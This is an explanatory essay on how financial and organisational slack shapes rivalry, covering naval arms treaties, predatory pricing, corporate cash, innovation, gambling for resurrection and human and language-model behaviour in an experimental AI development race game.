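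*Ferguson's Law* (2025) measures financial weakness more directly, by comparing what a great power spends on servicing its debt with what it spends on defence. It argues that an extended period of spending more on debt service is particularly dangerous, because the state may then have to cut its forces, default or let inflation erode the debt. In 2024, American net interest payments reached 3.1% of output and passed defence spending. The rule is meant to identify powers at risk of decline, so it does not predict which of two rivals will give up first.

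### A treaty that gave rivals slack

Britain and Germany tried to limit their race by agreement and failed. When the British war minister Richard Haldane visited Berlin in 1912, Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return for accepting British naval superiority. Britain already had that superiority and saw little reason to make a concession for it. 1914-1918-online adds that Tirpitz could block any agreement that successive German chancellors wanted.

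Ten years later, in February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy succeeded in limiting their fleets by signing the Washington Naval Treaty. The war had left Britain in debt, and the American Congress was reluctant to pay for the enormous fleet the navy had planned. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the signatories agreed not to build any capital ships for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

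The 5:5:3 ratio alone would have been a bad deal for Japan, so Japan asked for a further concession, and Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. A fleet that crosses an ocean needs bases for fuel and repairs, so a Japanese fleet three fifths the size of the American one could be enough to defend Japanese waters. Much as with the large map in Alexander's game, each country could keep fewer ships because its rivals would find it harder to attack.

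The savings were substantial but hard to reduce to one figure. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by proposing to scrap 66 ships, some of them unfinished, totalling nearly 1.9 million tons. American naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923, though some of that fall would have happened anyway because the country was still demobilising.

The treaty had no inspectors, but it set deadlines for making old ships unusable and required each government to tell the others when it began a replacement and how large it would be. The signatories could check much of this because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that naval attachés and journalists could watch. If a country broke the agreement, its rivals would have had time to respond before the new ship was ready. This removed most of the advantage of a surprise build-up, and that advantage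 was what had made peace hard to keep in the model of patient rivals.

Smaller ships were harder to control. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers of just under 10,000 tons. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to settle the matter. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. Italy and Japan also cheated on size by building cruisers that were heavier than they declared.

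The system ended mainly because Japan's leaders changed their minds about whether it benefited Japan. The navy's Treaty Faction supported the ratio, and one argument for it was that it restrained the United States more than Japan, because America could afford to build far more than five ships for every three Japanese ones. The rival Fleet Faction regarded the ratio as humiliating and dangerous, and it gained influence as Japan expanded into China. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%, and Japan had no prospect of keeping up.

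## Firms with deep pockets and firms without

A firm that can afford to lose money for longer than its rival has an advantage that it may never need to use. The American economist Lester Telser analysed this advantage in 1966 as the "long purse", meaning enough money to outlast a rival in a fight that costs both sides. Firms are useful for studying slack because economists can at least measure cash and debt from their published accounts, and because many firms face the same shock at once.

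### A price war with numbers

Suppose an established firm, the incumbent, has 100 in the bank, and a new firm enters its market with 30. The incumbent cuts its price below cost. It now loses 15 per period and the entrant loses 10, since the incumbent sells more units at the low price. The entrant runs out of money after three periods. The incumbent still has 55, enough to last three more.

Whether the fight is worth 45 to the incumbent depends on what it gains by winning. Suppose it earns 20 per period alone in the market and 8 when it shares the market. Each period of fighting then costs it 23 compared with sharing, and each later period alone earns it an extra 12. The next table shows how the entrant's reserves change the calculation, ignoring interest.

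| Entrant's cash | Periods the entrant lasts | Incumbent's cost of driving it out | Periods alone needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 23 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 69 | 6 |
| 60 | 6 | 138 | 12 |
| 70 | 7 | Cannot do it | – |

An entrant with 30 can work this out in advance. If the incumbent expects the market to last, it will fight and the entrant will lose everything, so the entrant stays out and the incumbent keeps its 100. Because no price war takes place, a researcher who counted price wars would miss the cases where the long purse worked best.

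Victory may not be worth so much. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, the economist Murray Rothbard argues that a beaten firm's factory survives its bankruptcy, so a new owner may buy it at a bargain price and compete at very low cost. He also cites another economist, Leeman, who objects that the smaller firm could close, wait for the incumbent to raise its price, and reopen. In the example, the incumbent has 55 left and can pay for only three more periods, so a second entrant with 40 would outlast it. An incumbent might therefore do better to buy the entrant than to ruin it, if competition law allows the purchase.

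American courts have become sceptical of complaints about such price wars. In a 1993 case between two tobacco companies, the Supreme Court required the complaining firm to show that its rival priced below cost and was likely to recover its losses. A court would have to estimate roughly what the last column of the table shows.

### Why nobody lends to the entrant

The more basic objection is that the entrant should be able to borrow. Its business is sound, since it would earn a profit in a peaceful market. With another 40 it could last seven periods against the incumbent's six. The incumbent would see that it could not win and would leave the entrant alone, so the entrant would never have to spend the 40. If a loan can save a good business without being spent, some lender ought to offer it, and the incumbent's long purse would no longer be an advantage.

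*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why lenders may hold back. Investors can't fully trust managers, so they threaten to stop funding a firm that performs badly. But this threat gives the firm's rivals a reason to make it perform badly, so that it loses its funding.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems conflict. Running the business costs 50 a year and brings in 40 in a bad year or 200 in a good year, which are equally likely. The investor pays the costs for up to two years but sees only the money that the manager hands over. In the second year, the investor can no longer threaten to withhold future funding, so the manager always reports a bad year, hands over 40, and keeps 80 on average. After a good first year, the manager will therefore hand over up to 120 to get funding for the second,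 which is the 40 that a bad year brings in plus the 80 that the manager expects to keep in the second year.

Suppose a rival would gain 50 if the firm closed after one year. Cutting prices would cost the rival 10 and raise the firm's chance of a bad first year from 50% to 90%. If a bad year always ends the funding, the price cut gains the rival 20 on average, which is more than it costs, so the rival goes ahead.

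| What the investor does after a bad first year | What the rival does | Investor's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never funds the second year | There is no rival | 25 |
| Never funds the second year | Cuts prices | −3 |
| Funds it half the time | Has nothing to gain from a price cut | 2.5 |
| Always funds it | Has nothing to gain from a price cut | −20 |

Unconditional funding would protect the firm completely, but the manager would then hand over only 40 each year and the investor would lose money. The best rule in the table lies between the extremes. It halves the rival's expected gain to 10, which is no more than the price cut costs, and still gives the manager some reason to be honest. Under this rule the investor earns only a tenth of what it would have earned without a rival, and if the numbers were slightly worse, nobody would fund the firm at all.

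Everyone in this model knows that the business is worth running. For a price war to work, the rival only has to damage the firm's relationship with its funders. An earlier version of the article, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, contrasts this with theories in which a price war works by persuading the victim that its market is poor.

A firm's slack therefore depends partly on how its investors treat bad news. Two firms with the same cash and equally good projects can differ greatly in how long they can survive poor results, because one has investors who will fund a second bad year and the other doesn't. The promise of funding deters a rival from cutting prices only if the rival knows about it.

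### Indebted trucking companies after deregulation

This is hard to test by comparing rich firms with poor ones, because good firms tend to become rich. A sudden change that hits a whole industry helps, because researchers can look at the finances each firm had before anyone reacted to it.

Until 1980, regulators limited which American trucking companies could carry freight and on which routes. The Motor Carrier Act of that year removed many of these barriers, and from 1980 to 1985 about 15,000 firms entered the industry while about 7,500 left. In *Survival of the Fittest or the Fattest?* (1998), Luigi Zingales asked whether the firms that survived were the most efficient or had the strongest finances.

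Zingales used each carrier's leverage, or reliance on borrowed money, from before deregulation to estimate how debt affected its chance of surviving afterwards. Heavily indebted carriers were less likely to survive, even compared with carriers that did equally well on various measures of efficiency. The effect was stronger in the less competitive part of the industry. Debt seemed to hurt carriers' chances by reducing their investment and lowering the price per ton-mile they could afford to charge.

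The strength of this design is its timing, because debts that a carrier took on under regulation can't have resulted from its later troubles in the open market. The most obvious alternative explanation is that badly run firms both borrow more and fail more. The efficiency measures address this only to the extent that they capture how well a firm was run. A manager who took risks with debt may also have taken other risks that don't appear in the accounts.

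The lower prices also have more than one possible explanation. Rivals may have pressed hardest on the weakest carriers, or customers may have demanded a discount from a carrier that might go bankrupt with their goods on board. In other industries, debt has had a different effect on prices. *Debt and Creative Destruction* (He and Matvos, 2012) cites earlier findings that supermarkets raised their prices after leveraged buyouts, in which the buyer borrows most of the purchase price. Such a supermarket earns more from its current customers but invests less in winning future ones, choosing the quick gain over the delayed payoff. Parise (2015) describes the evidence as mostly, though not entirely, consistent with the prediction that debt makes firms compete less aggressively.

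The trucking evidence shows that weak finances can eliminate firms that were no less efficient than the survivors on the available measures, but not that the survivors used their slack for anything with a delayed payoff.

### Cash reserves and market share

In *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, Fresard (2010) asked whether firms with more cash than their rivals later take customers from them, using data on 105 American product markets. An earlier version in his doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Corporate Cash Holdings* (2009), used manufacturing firms from 1973 to 2005. It measured each firm's cash as a share of its assets, subtracted the industry average, and divided the result by the industry's standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ. The division matters because having 5 percentage points more cash than the average rival means more in an industry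 where everyone holds about the same amount.

Fresard reports that a firm whose relative cash was one standard deviation higher increased its market share by 2.9% over the next two years. The increase is relative to its existing share, so a firm with 10% of the market would end up with about 10.3%. The gain was 1.8% in the thesis version. These effects are modest for two years, but a firm that repeated them for a decade would become noticeably larger.

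Causation could easily run the other way here, because firms prepare for the competition they expect. Haushalter, Klasa and Maxwell (2005), in *The Influence of Product Market Dynamics on the Firm's Cash Holdings*, found that firms hold more cash when they share more of their growth opportunities with rivals. In the model of *Innovation and Corporate Cash Holdings in the Era of Globalization* (2019), firms that plan to innovate keep cash because a project may run over budget before it produces anything, and investors won't cover the whole cost. A firm developing a promising product might therefore save first and grow later, and the growth would come from the product rather than the cash.

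Fresard used two methods to get around this. One relied on how much of a firm's assets are tangible, which here means buildings, machines, stock and unpaid invoices. Firms with different levels of tangible assets tend to hold different amounts of cash, and he argued that tangibility should not affect market share in any other way. That assumption is debatable, since a firm with a full warehouse can meet a sudden order that a competitor with less stock can't.

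The other method used large cuts in import tariffs. Such a cut suddenly strengthens foreign competition, and firms have to respond with the cash they already have. Fresard compared how the gap between cash-rich and cash-poor firms changed in the affected industries with how it changed elsewhere, a design called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose cash-rich firms grew 1 point faster than their rivals before a tariff cut and 4 points faster afterwards, while the gap in other industries stayed at 1. The estimated effect of cash would then be 3 points. In the actual data, firms with more cash did perform significantly better once foreign competition intensified.

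This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but governments don't cut tariffs at random. *The Downstream Impact of Upstream Tariffs* raises the concern that cuts may reflect lobbying, and that how hard firms lobby may depend on their prospects. Tariff cuts also don't give firms cash, and the firms that had saved before the cut may have had more careful managers, who would have coped better even without the savings.

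Fresard's thesis also found that firms gained market share when they drew down their reserves to spend on equipment, research and staff, but it found no such gain from spending on advertising or acquisitions. This looks more like investing through a difficult period than starving a rival, though data on sales and spending can't rule out price cuts. The thesis also offers rare evidence on firms that stay out of a market. Incumbents' cash seemed to discourage them, as one standard deviation more of it went with 5% fewer entries.

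In the thesis, cash had twice as large an effect in concentrated markets, where a few firms dominate, as in competitive ones, but in Fresard's later summary the effect was twice as large in competitive markets. In both, cash helps more when rivals are short of money, but neither is a reliable guide to how the benefit depends on the number of competitors.

### Long purses on both sides

If the entrant in the price war also had 100, neither firm would have an obvious reason to give up. Over six periods they would lose 150 between them, and customers would pay low prices for a while. Society may lose even more when the firms fight over a shrinking market.

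He and Matvos use American bookshops as an example. By 2005 Amazon had taken many of the bookshops' customers, yet the two big chains, Borders and Barnes & Noble, did not reduce their number of shops. Each chain kept its shops open largely to take business from the other. Borders went bankrupt in February 2011, and Barnes & Noble declined to buy its shops, 70% of which were within five miles of a Barnes & Noble. In He and Matvos's model, an industry has room for only one of two firms, and each hopes the other will leave. Debt makes a firm's owners give up sooner, which ends the wasteful contest. A government could therefore make society better off by subsidising debt.

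The result depends on how long demand stays low. If it will recover soon, firms that should have survived fail because of their debt. If the customers have gone for good, cash reserves only let both firms keep losing money. Owners often can't tell at the time which situation they are in, so they may describe a hopeless business as an investment that has not yet paid off.

Elimination can also take a very long time. *Why Do Unsuccessful Companies Survive?* examines American airlines that stayed in business despite sustained losses. It cites evidence from the consultancy McKinsey that the industry used up capital in every year but one between 1981 and 2006. The airlines had little spare money, but lessors, creditors and bankruptcy courts can keep an airline operating long after a simple model would have eliminated it. The arithmetic of the ten-turn example applies only if someone shuts the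 losing firm down.

### Too much slack inside a company

Management researchers define organisational slack as resources beyond the minimum needed to produce a given amount of output. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) measured it in 264 departments of two multinational companies by asking managers how much output would fall if their department lost a tenth of its staff time or its budget. A smaller expected fall indicated more slack.

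Innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount of slack and lower in those with more or less. Nohria and Gulati propose that slack lets people experiment with ideas that may not work, but also weakens discipline, so managers are slower to stop unpromising projects. In their account, the additional experiments outweigh the lost discipline when slack is low, but not when it is high.

The shape needs more care than its popularity suggests. Researchers usually look for it by fitting a curve such as

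innovation = a + bS − cS²

where S is slack and c is positive. The curve peaks at S = b/(2c). If b is 10 and c is 1, the peak comes at 5. But if no department in the data has more than 4 units of slack, every department would benefit from having more, and the data show only that each extra unit helps less than the last. It takes a fair number of observations beyond the peak to show that slack can be excessive.

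Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, repeated the exercise with financial data on American listed companies from 1993 to 2011. They found a similar relationship between financial slack and research and development spending, including during downturns. Company accounts don't rely on managers' assessments of their own departments, which may be wrong. But research spending is an input to innovation, and an undisciplined company might spend a lot and discover little.

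Other researchers disagree about how slack affects innovation and risk-taking. Some have found that one or the other rises with slack, others that it falls, and some deny that slack has any direct influence. The answer probably depends on the kind of slack, since idle engineers, unused machines and money in the bank are not equally easy to turn into something new. In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues studied free time and found that people in American college towns posted more projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter during school breaks.

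The slack measured in this research differs a little from the slack of Rome or the Aztecs. A department that would struggle without a tenth of its budget is short of resources, but no rival department is about to eliminate it. The studies are therefore better evidence of what people do with spare resources than of who survives long enough to use them. They give some support to the objection to tenure that protection doesn't make anybody invest.

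### Competition and innovation

In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reported another inverted U, this time between competition and innovation. Among 17 British industries studied from 1973 to 1994, those with moderate competition innovated the most. The economists treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Because innovation can also change profit margins, they used policy changes, such as privatisations and the creation of the European single market, as outside sources of variation in competition.

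Their explanation depends on whether rivals are level. Suppose two level firms each earn 40 under soft competition and 10 under fierce competition. A firm one step ahead earns 100, and a firm one step behind earns nothing. A level firm gains 60 by pulling ahead under soft competition, and 90 under fierce competition because it was earning less to begin with. A follower gains 40 by drawing level under soft competition but only 10 under fierce competition. More competition therefore makes level firms innovate more and followers innovate less.

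The curve comes from the mix of industries. When competition is weak, level firms are in no hurry to get ahead, so many industries stay level, and more competition makes their firms try harder. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead. Most industries then consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition discourages the follower further.

Later research supports the mechanism more strongly than the curve. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Aghion and co-authors let pairs of participants invest in moving one step up a technological ladder. More competition raised investment by level players and lowered it among those who were behind, particularly when the game had a short horizon. But in 2013 Aamir Hashmi applied the 2005 approach to American manufacturing and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. He suggested that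 the British results differed because British industries contained more level rivals. Juan Correa re-examined the British data in 2012 and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s, but found no relationship after that.

*Innovation and Corporate Cash Holdings in the Era of Globalization* notes that studies of imports also conflict. David Autor and co-authors found that American firms patented less when Chinese imports increased, while Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that European firms patented more. Studies of American tariff cuts have found that the average affected firm reduces its capital spending, whereas Fresard's cash-rich firms expanded. Some argue that foreign competition also shifts investment away from assets that take a long time to pay off, as one would expect if the added pressure had used up the firms' slack.

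There is also evidence against patience. Giannetti and Yu (2016), in *Adapting to Radical Change*, found that firms with more short-term investors coped better with large and lasting shocks. These firms introduced new products and replaced executives more readily. Patient investors may keep waiting for a plan to pay off after a shock has made it worthless.

None of the firms in the 2005 model can go bankrupt. A follower stops investing because catching up would earn it too little, and extra cash would not change that. In the ten-turn example, by contrast, a competitor passes up a good investment because it may not survive long enough to benefit. These explanations call for different remedies, and researchers can't distinguish between them using only data on competition and patents.

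### Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

People on both sides of this argument often cite the same two laboratories. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, set up Bell Labs in 1925. Scientists there invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his theory of information there a year later. Others at the lab later created the Unix operating system and detected the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

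Minton argues in *Bell Labs' greatest output came during monopoly, not competition* that AT&T's monopoly profits paid for the lab's research, and that competition after the company's break-up gradually destroyed the conditions for fundamental work. AT&T certainly had slack. It could pay for years of physics without worrying that a rival telephone company would undercut it, although its customers, who had nowhere else to go, bore much of the cost.

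Critics of monopoly point to products AT&T did not sell, such as the answering machine. According to Communications of the ACM, Bell Labs played a major role in inventing magnetic recording tape, yet answering machines reached American homes only in the 1980s. A Bell engineer had built one in the 1930s, but managers stopped the work because they feared that people would trust the telephone less if it could record them. A company facing competition might have worried that a rival would sell the machine first.

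The two stories are compatible. Slack helped the scientists discover things, while monopoly gave AT&T a reason to keep discoveries that threatened its existing business off the market. In 1956 an antitrust settlement left the telephone monopoly in place but required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and co-authors found that other inventors, especially in young and small companies, then built more on Bell's patents. Most of the increase came outside telephone equipment, a market from which AT&T could still exclude competitors. The settlement worked a little like the rare migration between Bitbol and Schwab's bacterial groups, which lets an improvement spread without removing the isolation that helped produce it.

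The example of Bell Labs isn't enough to establish that monopolies produce great research. Many protected companies have no comparable research record, and Bell Labs also benefited from wartime advances in electronics and a great deal of military money. Its scientists faced practical demands too, since the telephone network needed something more reliable than vacuum tubes.

Xerox used the profits from its patented copiers to open its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Within a few years, researchers there had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and on-screen windows, as well as the Ethernet network and the laser printer. Alan Kay, one of the researchers, attributes these results to hiring excellent people and letting them choose their own goals. Xerox earned billions of dollars from laser printing, but it did not sell a computer based on this work until 1981, for more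 than $16,000. Apple's engineers had visited PARC in 1979, and in 1984 the Macintosh brought ideas similar to those Xerox had paid to develop to a much larger market.

By the late 1970s Xerox was losing much of its copier business to Japanese manufacturers, after an antitrust settlement in 1975 had made it license its patents. Its researchers still had slack, but its executives had much less, and they had an urgent reason to spend money on copiers instead of an expensive computer with an uncertain market. This timing suggests that the usual explanation, that Xerox was too comfortable to want to use what it had invented, is too simple.

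## Why competitors who fall behind take larger risks

Xerox's executives became more cautious as the company lost customers, but a competitor in trouble can also have good reason to gamble. If it must reach some minimum to stay in the contest, missing by a little is as bad as missing by a lot. It may then choose a plan with a worse average result if the results vary enough to give it a chance of reaching the minimum.

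Take a company that needs 100 at the end of the year to repay a loan and will have to close if it has less. A cautious plan leaves it with 90 on average, and a risky plan with only 80. But the risky plan's results have a standard deviation of 20, against 5 for the cautious plan. The company's chance of survival depends on how many standard deviations lie between its average result and the 100 it needs:

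z = (100 − average result) / standard deviation

To survive, the company needs the cautious plan to turn out 2 standard deviations better than average, or the risky plan only 1. If the results follow a normal distribution, the company survives 2% of the time with the cautious plan and 16% with the risky one. The next table repeats the calculation for companies in better and worse positions. In every row, the risky plan's average is 10 lower than the cautious plan's.

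| Average result of the cautious plan | Survival with the cautious plan | Survival with the risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 90 | 2% | 16% |
| 95 | 16% | 23% |
| 100 | 50% | 31% |
| 105 | 84% | 40% |
| 110 | 98% | 50% |

A company does better with the risky plan once the cautious plan's average falls below about 97. This threshold is below 100 because the risky plan lowers the company's average result by 10. If it didn't lower the average, the company would switch at exactly 100.

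A competitor that lacks slack may therefore refuse good investments, and it may also accept bad ones because it would probably fail anyway. A company that expected 150 from the cautious plan would survive the gamble 98% of the time, so it could take risks too, but it has no reason to take one that loses money on average.

To win a race, a competitor must beat its rival's result, so the weaker side gains from anything that gives luck a larger role. A side with 0.9 of its rival's strength wins 26% of fights at a decisiveness of 10. If it switched to a riskier way of fighting that reduced its strength to 0.7 of its rival's but lowered the decisiveness to 1, it would win 41%. The leader wants luck to matter less. In two-boat sailing races, the boat in front often copies the turns of the one behind so that both meet the same wind and the order stays the same.

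### Birds that must survive the night

*Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a standard model in which a small bird must build up enough reserves by nightfall to live until morning. For example, the bird might have time for ten more visits to a feeder. One feeder always gives four seeds, and the other gives either one or seven with equal probability. If the bird needs 34 more seeds, the constant feeder guarantees its survival, while the variable feeder supplies enough only 83% of the time. If it needs 46, it will certainly die at the constant feeder but has a 38% chance of surviving at the variable one.

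Biologists' energy-budget rule predicts that an animal will avoid variable food sources if it expects to get enough food and seek them if it doesn't. In an experiment published in 1990, yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, chose between a feeder that always gave four seeds and one that gave either one or seven with equal probability. The birds preferred the variable feeder at 1°C, when they needed more energy to stay warm, and the constant one at 19°C.

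Other animals have fit this pattern less well. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, mostly birds, bees and wasps. When the amount of food varied, the animals usually avoided the variable option and were sometimes indifferent. Their energy budget affected this choice only in some studies. When the waiting time varied, they always preferred the variable option.

Kacelnik and Bateson think the way animals perceive quantities explains this general pattern better. A given difference is harder to notice when the quantities are larger (Weber's law). The gap between one seed and four therefore seems larger than the gap between four and seven, which makes the variable feeder less attractive. The same bias gives extra weight to very short waits. But this bias doesn't explain why a cold bird should choose differently from a warm one, and in 1996 the threshold model was the only theory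 that did.

Some of the early support was also weaker than it looked. In several experiments before 1990, researchers made the birds wait longer after a large reward to keep their total intake steady, so the variable feeder varied in delay as well as amount. Animals prefer variable delays whether or not they are hungry. The junco experiment avoided this problem by changing the temperature instead.

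Most of the experiments published by 2013 did not find the predicted switch, and failures became more common over time, even though journals probably favour positive results. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* responds with a "gradual" budget rule, in which the preference for risk changes by degrees. This change seems reasonable, since the two plans in the company example are almost equally good near the point where the company should switch. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a small shift is hard to distinguish from no shift.

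### Gambling for resurrection

Economists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a failing bank takes large risks to save itself. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 95. Safe loans would raise the assets to 97, and the owners would get nothing because depositors have the first claim. A risky loan has a 20% chance of raising the assets to 130 and an 80% chance of reducing them to 70, for an average of 82. The owners would keep 30 if the loan succeeded and lose nothing more if it failed, so they would gain 6 on average. The average loss to depositors, or to the government if it insures them, would be 24 with the risky loan, compared with 3 with safe loans.

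The bird and the bank gamble for slightly different reasons. The bird suffers the whole harm of a bad result and takes the risk only because it would otherwise die. The bank's owners have the added incentive that someone else would bear part of the loss, so they would be tempted to take some bad risks even if the bank were still slightly above the minimum.

The usual example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. These associations took deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates, so they lost money when interest rates rose and they had to pay depositors more. Many were insolvent by the early 1980s, but regulators let them stay open and Congress allowed them to make riskier loans. In 1997 Benjamin Esty reported that associations owned by shareholders took more risk than those owned by their depositors. The theory predicts this because shareholders would collect the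 profits of a successful gamble.

Gambling can explain only part of the damage, because rising interest rates had made many of the associations insolvent before they gambled. George Akerlof and Paul Romer also argued in 1993 that some owners were looting their associations. Such owners pay themselves as much as possible before the collapse and do not need the risky loans to succeed. Evidence from company pension funds points against the theory more directly. Joshua Rauh found in 2009 that American companies with weak finances and underfunded pension plans put more of the plans' money into safe assets, while stronger companies put more into shares.

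Political leaders face a similar choice when a war goes badly. A leader who expects prison or death after a moderate defeat has little more to fear from a total one, and may keep fighting for a small chance of victory. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans uses this argument to explain why Germany's leaders increased their aims in the First World War as their prospects worsened. In 1917 they began unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war.

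A mistaken forecast could explain the same decision. The German naval staff had predicted that the submarines would force Britain to make peace within five months, and a government that believed this might have taken the risk even from a stronger position. Broader evidence also offers the theory little support. In 2003 Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans reported that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start international conflicts. These leaders may have feared that a war would weaken them further, or their rivals may have left them alone.

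### An AI race between pairs of people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment in which pairs of strangers played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

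Unsafe choices carried a delayed risk. A winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose it. The loser faced no setback and kept the small payments from each round.

The next table gives a player's average earnings when both players always make the same choice, using the payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han calculated.

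| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Safe do much better than two who always choose Unsafe. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can do even better by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, that player wins by half a step, has only a 7% chance of a setback, and earns about 103 on average. This temptation to take a small risk at the right moment is easy to miss in a table that compares only unchanging strategies.

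The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They had registered their main hypotheses in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, which they measured before the race with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both maximum risk levels.

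The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and people in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% version was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after they adjusted for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. The groups were not closely matched, since 69% of participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

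In Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe, the predicted chance would be about 65% if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead. This resembles the sailing leader's tactic, although a player who copied a rival's Unsafe choice may also have been retaliating or trying to keep up.

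The effect of position was weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, being one full step further behind would raise it to about 57%. This effect was only just significant in the full model, which included players' first-round choices (p = 0.048), and was not significant in the model without them (p = 0.113).

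Even this result applies only after both players have chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, and players further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler models with the same effect in every situation, being ahead was also associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, but not significantly at the 5% level.

Both players play the same number of rounds, so a player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often. This rule explains why winners chose Unsafe more often than losers. It also means that the player who is behind is always the one who has been more cautious so far. That makes it hard to separate the effect of being behind from the habits of cautious people, who may keep choosing Safe for the same reasons as before.

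The rival's previous move isn't the strongest predictor in every analysis. In the type of model the researchers had registered, the strongest predictor was the player's own last move, and people who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. The rival's move narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), as did position (p = 0.064). This model gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, which may absorb some of players' tendency to copy each other.

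The paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, therefore overstates the findings. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people's choices follow their rivals' choices, but only weak evidence that being behind makes them take more risks. The analyses were exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causes. The game also poorly represents a competitor close to elimination, because the loser keeps its earnings and escapes the setback. At the 90% maximum, a player who starts Safe and then matches an always-Unsafe rival loses a nine-round race by half a step but earns about 17, while the rival earns only about 12 on average.

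### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in the same game with the same three levels of risk. Each model played against copies of itself, and the study compared 60 sequences of choices per model with those of 340 people. Most of the models were small and cheap, not the strongest their makers offered.

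The next table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The other columns come from a statistical model used to predict the next choice from five pieces of information. They show the share of the model's predictions that rested on each of two of those pieces.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move | Weight of the gap between players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
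| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it hardly responded to the rival's last move. People also differed far more from one another than copies of a model did. Their sequences of choices covered all eleven common patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into just three mostly Safe ones.

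Such comparisons can easily mislead, as the figure for Claude Opus 5 shows. The model chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last move predicted the model's next one even if neither was responding to the other. The people reacted less sharply to the risk level, choosing Unsafe equally often at 60% and 90%.

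Instructions affected the models much more than measured risk preferences affected people. The researchers gave five of the seven models descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's choices among the gambles had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe in the race. The comparison is imperfect, because the descriptions were instructions for the race, while the gambles measured people's preferences before it.

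Races with three to five players give mixed evidence on whether falling behind leads to larger risks. Without a description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With the descriptions that favoured the most risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often than those in last place, 63% of the time compared with 50%. Pham and colleagues point out that a copy that often chooses Unsafe will tend to become the leader, so this reversal does not necessarily mean that leading made it take more risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

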